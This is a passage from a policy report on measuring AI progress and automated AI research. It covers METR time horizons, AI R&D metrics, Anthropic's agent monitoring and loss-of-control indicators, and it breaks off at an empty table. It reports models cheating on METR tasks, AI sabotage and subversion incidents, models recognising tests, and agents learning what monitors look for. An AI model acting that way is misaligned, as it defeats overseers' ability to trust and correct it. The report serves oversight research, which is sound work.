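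The group added two other measures, one of which is *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The group assumes that the excess of this uplift over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in mid-2026, a doubling time of 5 months for the excess, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. On these estimates, the excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4¼ doublings, or 21 months.

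The calculation's first input is weak. A METR study put uplift at between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought the study was biased downward, and Kokotajlo took 1.04 as something like a lower bound. A survey of Anthropic's employees in April 2026 gave an average of 4. If the uplift were 1.04, the excess would need almost nine doublings, which would take nearly four years instead of 21 months.

The other measure is revenue, which is much easier to observe. The group found that the annualised revenue of the leading AI company rose tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, a combined score of AI ability. Revenue also depends on how much computing power a company devotes to customers and on its margins, so it is an indirect measure of what AI can do.

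All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. I would give the agreement less weight, because the group concedes that it may have subconsciously biased its choice of parameters toward what it already believed.

His forecasts have moved both later and earlier. When the group graded its predictions for 2025, his median date for full coding automation was 2029. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November 2026, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted him as saying "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all".

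That month's main new evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that capability gains at the company were coming roughly twice as fast as before. In *AI 2027*, AI speeds up software research 1.9 times by the end of 2026. The two figures measure different things, so the match may be partly luck. But uplift had been the marker furthest behind the scenario, scoring only 17% in the first grading. A commenter on the blog Second Thoughts, apparently a co-author, explained that the score was low mostly because the group had reduced its estimate of where uplift stood at the start. The blogger Zvi concluded in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that events were several months ahead of the scenario.

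### What happened to the time horizon

METR's time horizon became the best-known measure of AI progress because its unit is easy to grasp. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), with others at METR, introduced it by timing skilled people on a set of mostly technical tasks and then giving the same tasks to AI models. For each model, METR fits a curve of the chance of success against the time a person needs. The horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to 50%. A 12-hour horizon therefore means that the model has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person 12 hours, not that it works alone for 12 hours. The best models in that first study had a horizon of around 50 minutes.

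The estimated growth rate of the time horizon depends on the tasks as well as the models. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. A government indicator with a threshold of, say, 150 days would have been triggered even though no model had changed.

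The suite also had few long tasks. The critique *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 in the range of lengths that then mattered, most of them cybersecurity challenges and machine-learning engineering, which AI companies train their models to do. Success on one or two more of them could raise a model's horizon considerably. The uncertainty grew accordingly. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data, gives these figures:

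| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |

Between the first and last of these models, the 50% horizon grew almost 2.5-fold, while the 80% horizon grew less than 1.5-fold. A government that cares whether AI can work unsupervised should probably watch the 80% horizon.

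In May 2026, METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, it scored OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model had cheated. Counting cheating as failure must give the lowest figure and counting it as success the highest. At one doubling every four months, the gap between the lowest and highest figures amounts to about a year and a half of progress. The sample Take-Off watch list had a threshold of one month of work, about 160 hours, which GPT-5.6 Sol either passed easily or fell far short of, depending on the count. A threshold on this measure therefore needs a rule about cheating. METR can't settle that rule from the data alone, since a model that cheats may or may not have been able to do the task honestly.

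METR has since fixed some of this. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented results from a suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing a report by The Information, says that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Two more doublings would bring it to a month in the spring of 2027, before the watch list's mid-2027 deadline.

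Progress on that scale would still miss one of the AI Futures Project's markers. A central path at the AI 2027 scenario's speed has an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. Reaching that from February's 70 minutes would take nearly seven doublings in ten months, or one every six weeks. The marker was on pace at the start of the year because the path curves steeply upward, and its early part is hard to tell from ordinary exponential growth.

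It is also unclear how closely the tasks resemble real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That implies a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, compared with METR's figure of a week. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such figures that METR's chart and *AI 2027* both overstate what AI can do, and that the gap is widening. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the gap may come from staff giving the agents harder tasks as the agents improve. The success rate still doubled in seven months, so Naam's evidence is stronger against the level of METR's figures than against the idea that progress is fast.

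### Forecasts as a baseline for surprise

Whether a result should count as a sign of a jump depends partly on what people expected. Forecasts that a panel recorded beforehand give an estimate of those expectations, and nobody can adjust it afterwards.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs such a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records on past questions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts for AGI of 2050 from the experts and 2047 from the superforecasters, assuming that it arrives before 2100. It defines AGI as AI that beats a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. One year's results can't test dates so far off, but the institute thinks recent benchmark scores show that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

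The record for 2025 is more mixed. In a survey that the AI Futures Project discusses, forecasters expected a best score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and the actual best score was 81%. But they underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. An official who looked only at the benchmark would have concluded that AI was progressing more slowly than forecast.

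A forecasting panel's disagreements may be more useful than its median. Epoch AI found that forecasters who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores, for example on the mathematics test FrontierMath. The questions on which these forecasters differ most from those with longer timelines best distinguish a jump from steady progress, because each group's forecasts approximate the chance of a result under one of the two scenarios. The method fails where people doubt the benchmarks themselves, since someone can expect very high scores and still think that human-level AI is decades away.

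### What counts as a jump

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The best AI score at its release in March 2026 was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. That looks like a jump on any definition. Over roughly the same period, however, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rose at close to its usual speed. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, compared with a trend of 14 since September 2024.

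Percentages move slowly near 0 and 100 and quickly in between, so steady improvement can produce a sudden rise. If the ARC-AGI-3 score is treated as a success rate, the odds of success rose from 1 to 199 in March to about 1 to 2.3 by July and 1.7 to 1 by September. In both periods the odds roughly tripled every month. Three scores from different models are weak evidence, but they show no acceleration.

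The score also depends on the *harness*, the software around a model that manages things like its memory. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's context-management features. So changing the harness alone can raise the score by 37 points.

For a government, the ARC-AGI-3 result is mostly a warning that "AI can't do that" may not stay true for long. A ministry that relies on AI failing at some task, such as an exam or an identity check, may have less than six months between the first sign of trouble and AI succeeding at the task. The result is weak evidence of a general jump in capability, because people design new benchmarks to be hard for current models, and scores often rise fast from near zero even when progress is steady. The combined index is a better indicator of a general jump, though it reacts more slowly. A hypothetical threshold might be a gain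 of 14 points in six months, twice the present rate.

Doubling the rate might still be too low a threshold for a rapid jump. Epoch AI found that its index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, and few people would describe 2024 as the start of such a jump. High index scores also don't guarantee good performance on real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none of them, including the two that lead the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

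Another limit of the index is that it covers only publicly available models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8), based on the company's own index, which includes unreleased models. Zvi notes that the public models alone are consistent with a one-time jump followed by a return to the old rate, and that the acceleration is clear only when internal models are included. OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's index shows much less acceleration. The Russian outlet iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives a rate of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. METR cautions that the Anthropic index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement, and that the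 earlier pace may have been unusually slow.

If the doubling in the pace of progress at Anthropic is real, it could be a one-time rise to a new steady rate or the first stage of a runaway acceleration, and the two would look the same for some months. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the doubling as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. Continued acceleration requires each gain in ability to produce a larger one, and a shortage of computing power for experiments could still prevent that later on. A further rise in the pace, from twice the old rate to three or four times, would distinguish a runaway from a one-time rise, but an official who waited for that sign would see it only when each month brought several times as much progress as a month in 2025.

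## Automated AI research: fourteen metrics and what the published readings show

Whether progress at a company like Anthropic keeps accelerating depends partly on how much of its research AI systems now do. Benchmarks show this only indirectly, since a model that can do a task in a test may not be doing it at work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics that would show it more directly. It defines AI research and development (AI R&D) as the whole process of building and improving AI systems, including safety research, from choosing ideas to running experiments and analysing the results. The metrics are meant to track how much of this work AI does, how fast AI is improving, and whether people still oversee the process.

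### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI research as understanding the process and using that understanding to control it, for example by checking AI-written code for errors. Their *oversight gap* is the difference between the oversight the research needs and the oversight it gets. They treat a company's capacity for oversight, such as its expert staff and monitoring tools, as a separate quantity because a company with plenty of reviewers may still skip reviews to save time or money.

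Suppose AI systems write 1,000 changes a week that people ought to review, and staff review 900 of them, leaving a gap of 100 unreviewed changes. A year later the systems write 10,000 such changes a week, and staff with better tools review 5,000. Staff now review more than five times as many changes, but the gap has grown to 5,000. A government that counted only reviews would think oversight had improved.

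Automation could also narrow the gap. If AI writes the routine code, researchers have more time for checking. AI systems leave logs that reviewers can audit, and companies can monitor them continuously, which human staff would not accept. But researchers who no longer write code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes, and companies may employ fewer of them. Faster progress also makes each decision to train a new model more consequential, since it could produce a much larger jump in ability than it would today.

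Chan and colleagues track changes in the need for oversight but don't say how much is enough, because people disagree about how much delay or expense a given amount of safety is worth. The gap therefore has no agreed unit or threshold, so officials could learn that it had widened but not whether it was dangerous.

### The fourteen metrics

The metrics fall into four groups, depending on whether a company would collect them through experiments, surveys, daily operations or organisational records. Chan and colleagues rate each metric for feasibility and for sensitivity, which is roughly how much disclosing it could hurt the company.

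| Group | Metric | What a change would suggest | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | 1. AI scores on research tasks | Rise: AI could do more of the research | High | Low |
| Experimental | 2. Results of AI-only, human-only and mixed teams | AI-only teams pull ahead: people add less | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Experimental | 3. Share of staged sabotage that oversight catches | Rise: more capacity for oversight | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
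| Experimental | 4. Deceptive or other unwanted behaviour in tests | Rise: more need for oversight | High | Low to moderate |
| Experimental | 5. Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given score | Larger fall: faster progress | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Survey | 6. Staff views on AI use and productivity | Larger speed-ups: more automation | High | Low |
| Survey | 7. AI use in high-stakes decisions | Rise: more automation, more need for oversight | Low to moderate | High |
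| Operational | 8. How researchers spend their time | Shift to directing and reviewing AI: more automation | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Operational | 9. Defects in AI-produced work | Rise: wider oversight gap | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Operational | 10. Subversion incidents | Rise: more need for oversight | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Organisational | 11. Number of researchers and spread in their performance | Fall in numbers: more automation | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
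| Organisational | 12. Distribution of computing power | Shift to running AI internally: more automation | Moderate to high | High |
| Organisational | 13. Capital share of R&D spending | Rise: possibly more automation | High | Moderate |
| Organisational | 14. Actions that AI may take without approval | Longer list: more automation, more need for oversight | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

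Companies already publish AI systems' scores on research tasks. These scores are a leading indicator, because systems must be able to do the work before companies can hand it over, but most of the tests cover software engineering. Comparing teams of people and AI systems with AI systems working alone is more informative. If the mixed teams do better, people still contribute something, and if those people mostly checked the AI's work, their checking must have improved it.

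A company can test its oversight by instructing an AI system to sabotage an experiment or hide a weakness in code, then counting how often its monitoring catches the attempt. This doesn't show how often AI systems would attempt sabotage without instructions. Tests for deception and similar behaviour are meant to measure that, but the best models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so the results may be too reassuring.

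A company can cheaply survey its researchers on how much AI speeds up each kind of task, or whether it could replace a new junior colleague. The answers are subjective, and researchers may leave out tasks they have completely handed over to AI because they no longer think of them as part of the job.

The survey on high-stakes decisions, a much more unusual metric, would cover choices such as starting a large training run, dividing computing power between teams or releasing a model. For each decision, staff would record how the AI was overseen and whether it proposed the options, analysed the data, drafted the memo or made recommendations that people adopted almost unchanged. Staff may understate the AI's role to protect their reputations. Chan and colleagues recommend this metric to companies as one of the most feasible starting points for tracking oversight, yet they rate its feasibility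 low to moderate because companies would first have to define which decisions count.

Among the operational metrics, time tracking would probably give the best picture of daily work. Software would sort what appears on researchers' screens into categories. A shift in researchers' time from writing code to directing AI systems and reviewing their output would be strong evidence of automation. The software would miss thinking done away from the screen, and employees may reasonably object to being tracked.

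A *subversion incident* is a real attempt by an AI system to undermine the research process, for example by sabotaging an experiment, manipulating evaluation results or hiding its own misbehaviour. For each one, the company would record what happened, how it was discovered, how serious it was, and whether the system seemed to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions. The count is hard to interpret because it can rise when systems behave worse or when monitoring improves, and it can stay low when systems have learned to evade detection.

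Headcount has a similar weakness. It might fall as AI replaces researchers, but it might also rise for years, because the work AI can't yet do becomes more valuable. Permission lists show what AI systems are allowed to do without a person's approval, such as changing the code of a live product. But they describe policy, and in practice staff may grant exceptions easily or approve requests without reading them.

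Chan and colleagues admit that many of the metrics are lagging indicators, so there may be little time to act once they change. Companies would also collect most of the data and might understate automation for fear of government intervention. Outside evaluators could corroborate some of the results.

### Four metrics for governments

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting systems. They name four promising metrics: AI use in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents (AI systems working against the people in charge), the distribution of computing power, and capital share. All four are commercially sensitive to some degree, so companies are unlikely to publish them fully.

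They suggest that companies might report industry-wide totals, which would protect each company's secrets. But automated research could take off at one company first, and an average across five or six companies would dilute the signal when it mattered most. A government that accepted totals would at least want the highest value as well as the average, although that might reveal which company it came from.

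Capital share is the easiest of the four to collect, because companies already keep the accounts. The formula is:

capital share = (computing costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending, including staff, computing and other costs) × 100

If AI systems take over work from people, spending should shift from salaries to computing, but it can also shift for other reasons. In the invented example below, a company spends $6 billion of its $8 billion R&D budget on computing. A year later, it spends $12 billion of $14.5 billion, which raises its capital share from 75% to 83%.

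| Spending in $ billion | Before | After, with automation | After, with a plain chip build-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running AI systems that do research | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Training and experiments | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| Staff and other costs | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 8 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| Capital share | 75% | 83% | 83% |

With automation, the company spends most of the extra money on running AI systems that do research. In the build-out, it mostly trains bigger models, and its researchers work much as they did before. An official who saw only the capital share could not tell the two cases apart, and if both were equally likely to raise it, the increase would have no diagnostic value. Chan and colleagues add that changes in chip prices or wasteful use could also raise the share. If chips had doubled in price, the company could have paid $12 billion for computing power that used to cost $6 billion.

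The distribution of computing power distinguishes the first two cases. With automation, the share of the R&D computing budget used to run AI systems rises from a sixth to half, while in the build-out it stays at a sixth. This metric is imperfect because companies classify their activities differently, and more efficient models could do more of the research for less money. Still, the two figures together are much more informative than either alone, which is a good reason to collect both.

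Like a benchmark score, capital share moves less as it approaches 100%. In the example, the ratio of computing costs to all other costs rose 60%, from 3 to 4.8, and the share rose by 8 points. Another 60% increase in the ratio would add less than 6 points. A government with a threshold in percentage points would therefore find each further shift toward computing harder to detect, so it might do better to track the ratio.

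### Why new data may not settle the dispute

A deeper objection is that people who disagree about automated research would read even perfect data differently. In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways the participants thought automation might go. One is named after Amdahl's law, a rule in computer science that speeding up part of a process helps less and less as the slow parts come to dominate.

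| Model | AI's share of the research | Pace of AI progress | Role of human researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Rises toward all of it | Keeps accelerating | Shrinks toward nothing |
| Fizzle | Keeps rising | Levels off fairly early | Shrinks |
| Amdahl's law | Rises, then stops short | Manageable | They do the tasks AI can't |
| Expanding pie | Rises on existing tasks | Possibly very fast | They keep moving to new kinds of task |

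AI's share of the research is the most obvious thing to measure, but it does little to show which of the four models is right because it rises in all of them, at least at first.

Participants with strong views tended to expect either rapid progress toward superintelligence or slower progress that would level off while people were still better at some important things. Each camp had assumptions that could explain away contrary evidence. For example, people who expected slow progress might cite AI models' trouble using a mouse and keyboard as a sign of limited general intelligence. People who expected fast progress could answer that the models only needed better software tools and would soon catch up.

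Someone who expects fast progress might point to the growing share of tasks that AI can do. Someone who expects slow progress could answer that those tasks are unusually easy to specify and check, so automating them quickly only means that research will reach the next bottleneck sooner. Toner and colleagues concluded that it may be hard either to detect or to rule out an *intelligence explosion* in advance, meaning a period when AI improvements build on one another and progress becomes extremely fast.

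The objection is strong against any metric that both camps expect to rise. Adding more metrics helps only if the camps expect different patterns.

The scenarios should produce different patterns, at least eventually. Explosion and fizzle differ in the pace of progress, which could be measured partly by how fast the computing power needed for a given score falls. Amdahl's law and the expanding pie differ in how researchers spend their time, which time tracking would show. Toner and colleagues similarly suggest that people may continue to have a role if researchers keep having to take on new kinds of tasks that are hard to automate.

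Chan and colleagues argue that metrics are most useful in combination, since one can make up for the weaknesses of another. If AI plays a larger part in high-stakes decisions while defects in AI-produced work stay rare, a company may be delegating sensibly. If defects are rising too, that is much more worrying. Combinations like these don't settle the long-run dispute, but they make some explanations harder to defend. Someone who believes that automation will stall can explain a rising share of AI-written code, but would find it much harder to explain a year in which the pace of progress tripled while researchers did less and less.

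The camps could make the data more useful by writing down in advance which values would surprise them. Toner and colleagues didn't ask participants to do this, but they did list indicators worth collecting. They marked three as especially valuable and feasible: how long a task AI can complete, how fast AI research is advancing, and the impressions of researchers inside the companies.

Timing is a harder problem. AI might do almost all of the research but still depend on people for one thing, such as choosing the research direction. If AI then learned to do that too, progress could speed up dramatically while Chan and colleagues' metrics barely moved. For earlier warning, Toner and colleagues suggest arranging tests by level, from engineering through running experiments and having ideas to setting strategy. The time AI takes to reach each level might indicate when it will reach the top. But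 they knew of no tests for the top two levels, where early warning would matter most.

### Anthropic's index of AI-led research

In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing its own measurements. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of Anthropic's research its Claude models do, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Two of these overlap with the metrics that Chan and colleagues wanted governments to collect confidentially.

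The first metric, the R&D Automation Index, uses an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* defines the top three levels. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, AI would find a problem, decide what to do, develop and test a solution, and put it into use by itself.

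Anthropic says that Claude led 26% of its AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured areas had reached AL5. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the starting point as 1% in March, which barely changes the trend.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 model-development tasks in its internal records and chat messages for July 2026, which it grouped into a hierarchy of 542 items. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model then assigned the levels. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI rate AI's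 work, as well as the lack of a standard method.

Outside assessors could reduce the problem by rating a sample of the same tasks. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access to its systems and data and have them monitor metrics like these. So far, nobody outside the company has published a check on the 26% figure.

There are other reasons for caution about the size of the rise. The index counts the kinds of task that Claude leads, so if Claude was just short of leading many of them in February, a modest improvement could have added a lot of them to the count within a few months. The list of tasks also dates from July. If Anthropic kept using it, the index would miss new kinds of work that researchers took on later, which would be the best evidence for the expanding pie.

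The index also doesn't measure speed. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the figure the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. As a rough estimate from Amdahl's law, if AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would speed up by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.26), or 1.35. This is well below METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at the company.

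Claude may also be speeding up roughly another 64% of the work, on which it only collaborates. If that work went 1.5 times as fast and the remaining 10% didn't change, the overall speedup would be about 1.9 times. The closeness of this figure to a doubling is weak evidence, because the calculation treats shares of tasks as shares of working time and ignores the growth in computing power. But it does show that partial automation could account for a doubling without runaway feedback.

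### Other published readings

In August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and an automated monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out. According to Mint, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or more than 20,000 in the month. A second system reviewed activity afterwards, flagging about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks and sending about 50 of them to people.

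Business Today adds that the second system flagged one or two transcripts in every thousand. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which the system passed about one in every one or two million to a person. Nearly all of this oversight is now done by AI systems or other software, since people can't read a hundred million transcripts. The automated checks may be good enough, but the published figures don't show how much misbehaviour they miss, so the staged-sabotage tests of Chan and colleagues would be a useful addition.

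A monitor may block honest mistakes as well as subversion, so the block rate isn't a count of subversion incidents. If the rate fell by half, agents might be behaving better, the monitor might be getting worse, or agents might be learning what the monitor looks for. A government would need details of the most serious cases as well as the rate.

The figures on computing power cover a single week in July. Safety work received about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI R&D, and about 12% of the portion used by AI-led research. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative and says that some safety research relies more on expert staff than on computing power. The figures give some indication of priorities, but they don't separate training from running AI systems internally, a split needed for the capital-share example.

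OpenAI instead announced a milestone in September, saying it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. GovAI, the research organisation where Chan works, says in its summary of the September paper that OpenAI reported systems "routinely completing" tasks of this length.

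That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's October figure of 46% for tasks that take only two to four hours. The gap may come partly from the words "well-defined", since real research tasks are often vague. Chan, Winter and colleagues also point out that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. OpenAI's success rate by length of task is a better indicator than a yes-or-no milestone, which doesn't let outsiders see how far above or below the threshold a system falls.

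Google has said that its staff use AI in almost all work involving coding, technical design or coming up with research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task". Chan, Winter and colleagues quote this alongside Anthropic's figures, but it is nearly useless as an indicator because it would be true whether AI did 5% of the work or 95%.

Comparisons of people and AI systems on the same research task are still rare. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes one on an open problem in AI safety. Anthropic's models achieved a performance improvement of 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar five to seven days. The result is impressive, but two people are too few to tell us much about researchers in general. The task also had a measurable score, and Fist and colleagues note that gains on work that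 a computer can check may not carry over to messier work.

The interval around METR's estimate extends both below and above a doubling, so a government whose threshold is a sustained doubling of the pace could not tell whether progress at Anthropic had crossed it. Even a clear doubling would not prove that automated AI research had caused it, since a company might also have bought more chips or hired more people. The threshold would therefore need to specify how long the faster pace must last and what else must stay the same.

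### How strong the feedback is

Automating AI research makes an intelligence explosion possible only if the resulting improvements are large enough to keep progress accelerating. Chan, Winter and more than 20 co-authors study this question, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They focus on software because a company can use better software almost at once, while new chips and factories take years.

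The key quantity is the *returns to research effort*, or r. In a simple version of the model, AI software becomes 2^r times as efficient each time cumulative research doubles. Once AI does all the research, the workforce grows in proportion to that efficiency, because the same chips can run more AI researchers. Each doubling of cumulative research then needs twice as much work as the last but has 2^r times as many researchers, so it takes 2 ÷ 2^r times as long.

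When r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. Progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when it is below 1. At 0.8, for example, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, so a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks.

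A value of 1.9 implies a much faster acceleration than 1.2. At 1.9, each doubling takes 54% as long as the one before, so the pace would be ten times faster after about four doublings. At 1.2, each takes 87% as long, and a tenfold increase would take about 17 doublings. A government might have time to react to the slower acceleration but not the faster one.

The estimates rely on limited historical data, and other factors could slow or prevent an explosion. Researchers need computing power to test ideas. Nobody knows whether their experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but if they do, the limited evidence suggests that software alone can't produce an explosion. Training runs can take three months or more, and some kinds of work may remain hard to automate for a long time. Chan, Winter and colleagues think that productivity gains from automation have not yet reached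 the level that would start an explosion, but that the newest systems are probably getting close.

Metrics of company spending are valuable here because, to estimate r, outsiders need to know how companies divide their R&D money among staff, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI researchers. Capital share isn't enough because it combines the last two. A company could report the three amounts separately with little extra work, and the figures would be relevant to both the extent of automation and the main disagreement at CSET's workshop.

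### What governments might track or require

Chan, Winter and colleagues urge governments to get a better view inside the companies, because a company could automate much of its research without any outward sign. They suggest that policymakers consider requiring standardised reports to governments and third-party auditors, covering three subjects:

- The likelihood of an explosion. Companies would report how far computing power, data, hard-to-automate tasks and slow processes hold them back, along with the spending data that estimates of r require.
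- Its onset. Companies would report the share of research contributions that AI systems make and how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient.
- Oversight and loss of control. Companies would report how they decide to give an AI system a wider role in research, where such systems take part in high-stakes decisions, how people oversee them, and what incidents have occurred.

Only the reports on onset would serve as warnings in the usual sense. Officials would use the reports on likelihood to judge how seriously to take a warning, and would need them well in advance. These reports would also be the hardest to standardise, because companies may not know what is holding back their research until they remove it.

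Fist and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommend that companies disclose much of the same information, but voluntarily. Companies would publish measures of general AI ability, of AI's ability to do AI research, and of automation inside the company. The last group includes staff numbers, the tasks that staff delegate to AI, the gap between internal and public models, and the split of computing power between experiments designed by AI systems and those designed by people. That split would help with the capital-share problem, since adding chips alone need not change it.

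They would have Congress protect whistleblowers and require companies to disclose only how they manage the risks, what incidents occur, and the documents that set out how a model should behave. They think that most commercial objections to publishing the other metrics are manageable, and that the public interest in companies' automation is extraordinary. If so, it is not obvious why publication should remain voluntary. Toner and colleagues offer a reason, reporting that some workshop participants with government experience said that companies share information informally quite willingly, and that strict legal duties might lead them to involve their lawyers and say less.

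However, voluntary publication lets companies choose what outsiders see. Toner and colleagues note that a company may share information selectively to attract investment. A company might also stop publishing a figure once it becomes alarming, which is when a government would most need it. Requiring a small set of metrics and leaving the rest voluntary would limit both problems. The four metrics that Chan and colleagues chose for confidential reporting are reasonable candidates for the required set.

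Fist and colleagues go further than the others in connecting the metrics to a decision. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Fist and colleagues thought the request too vague and proposed an "if-then" rule, under which the government would specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for them. If a company crossed the threshold, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff toward spreading existing AI more widely or making automated research safer.

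Thresholds for the fourteen metrics are left to later analysis. One threshold, based on a figure like Anthropic's, could be Claude leading half of the company's research. But the company rates its own tasks, and once a rating could cause it to lose computing power, it would have a reason to classify a borderline task as AL3.

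## Loss of control: seven indicators and a scale of warning levels

Loss of control begins when people can no longer switch an AI system off, not when they stop checking much of what it does. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, July 2025) found that governments had no common framework for analysing this danger. Experts didn't agree on which abilities could lead to it or which warning signs were best, and nobody had set clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Detection depended on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with limited outside checking.

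In China, at least, a national standards committee issued a guide to security emergencies in generative AI services in September 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). But a response plan is of little use until someone notices the emergency.

In February 2026, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposed seven indicators of loss of control and a scale of warning levels. They borrowed the method from Cold War warning intelligence. The list is a reasonable start, but two careful readers could rate the same incident three levels apart on the scale.

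### How the institute made the set

The institute runs a working group on AI risk, with members from AI companies, research organisations, universities and policy bodies. In April 2025 the group observed that researchers were discussing loss of control in detail while policymakers barely knew what the term meant. Its members wanted to know whether there had been any "warning shots", how to recognise one, and how to explain it to others. The institute held four closed meetings between April and October 2025, interviewed researchers and engineers, and ran two tabletop exercises simulating crises with elements of a loss of control. The exercises confirmed the gap in knowledge. The indicator set covers only general-purpose AI, mainly the large language models behind chatbots and the agents developers build on them.

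Closed meetings let company staff speak freely, but outsiders can't tell which indicators the group disagreed about. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also don't report a test of agreement like Ramsey and Boerner's, so it is unclear how often two analysts would classify the same incident the same way.

### The seven indicators

*Alignment* here means that a system pursues the goals people intended. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues document eleven kinds of case and assign some of them to several indicators. The last column shows how many kinds they assign to each indicator.

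| Indicator | Definition | Possible traces | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
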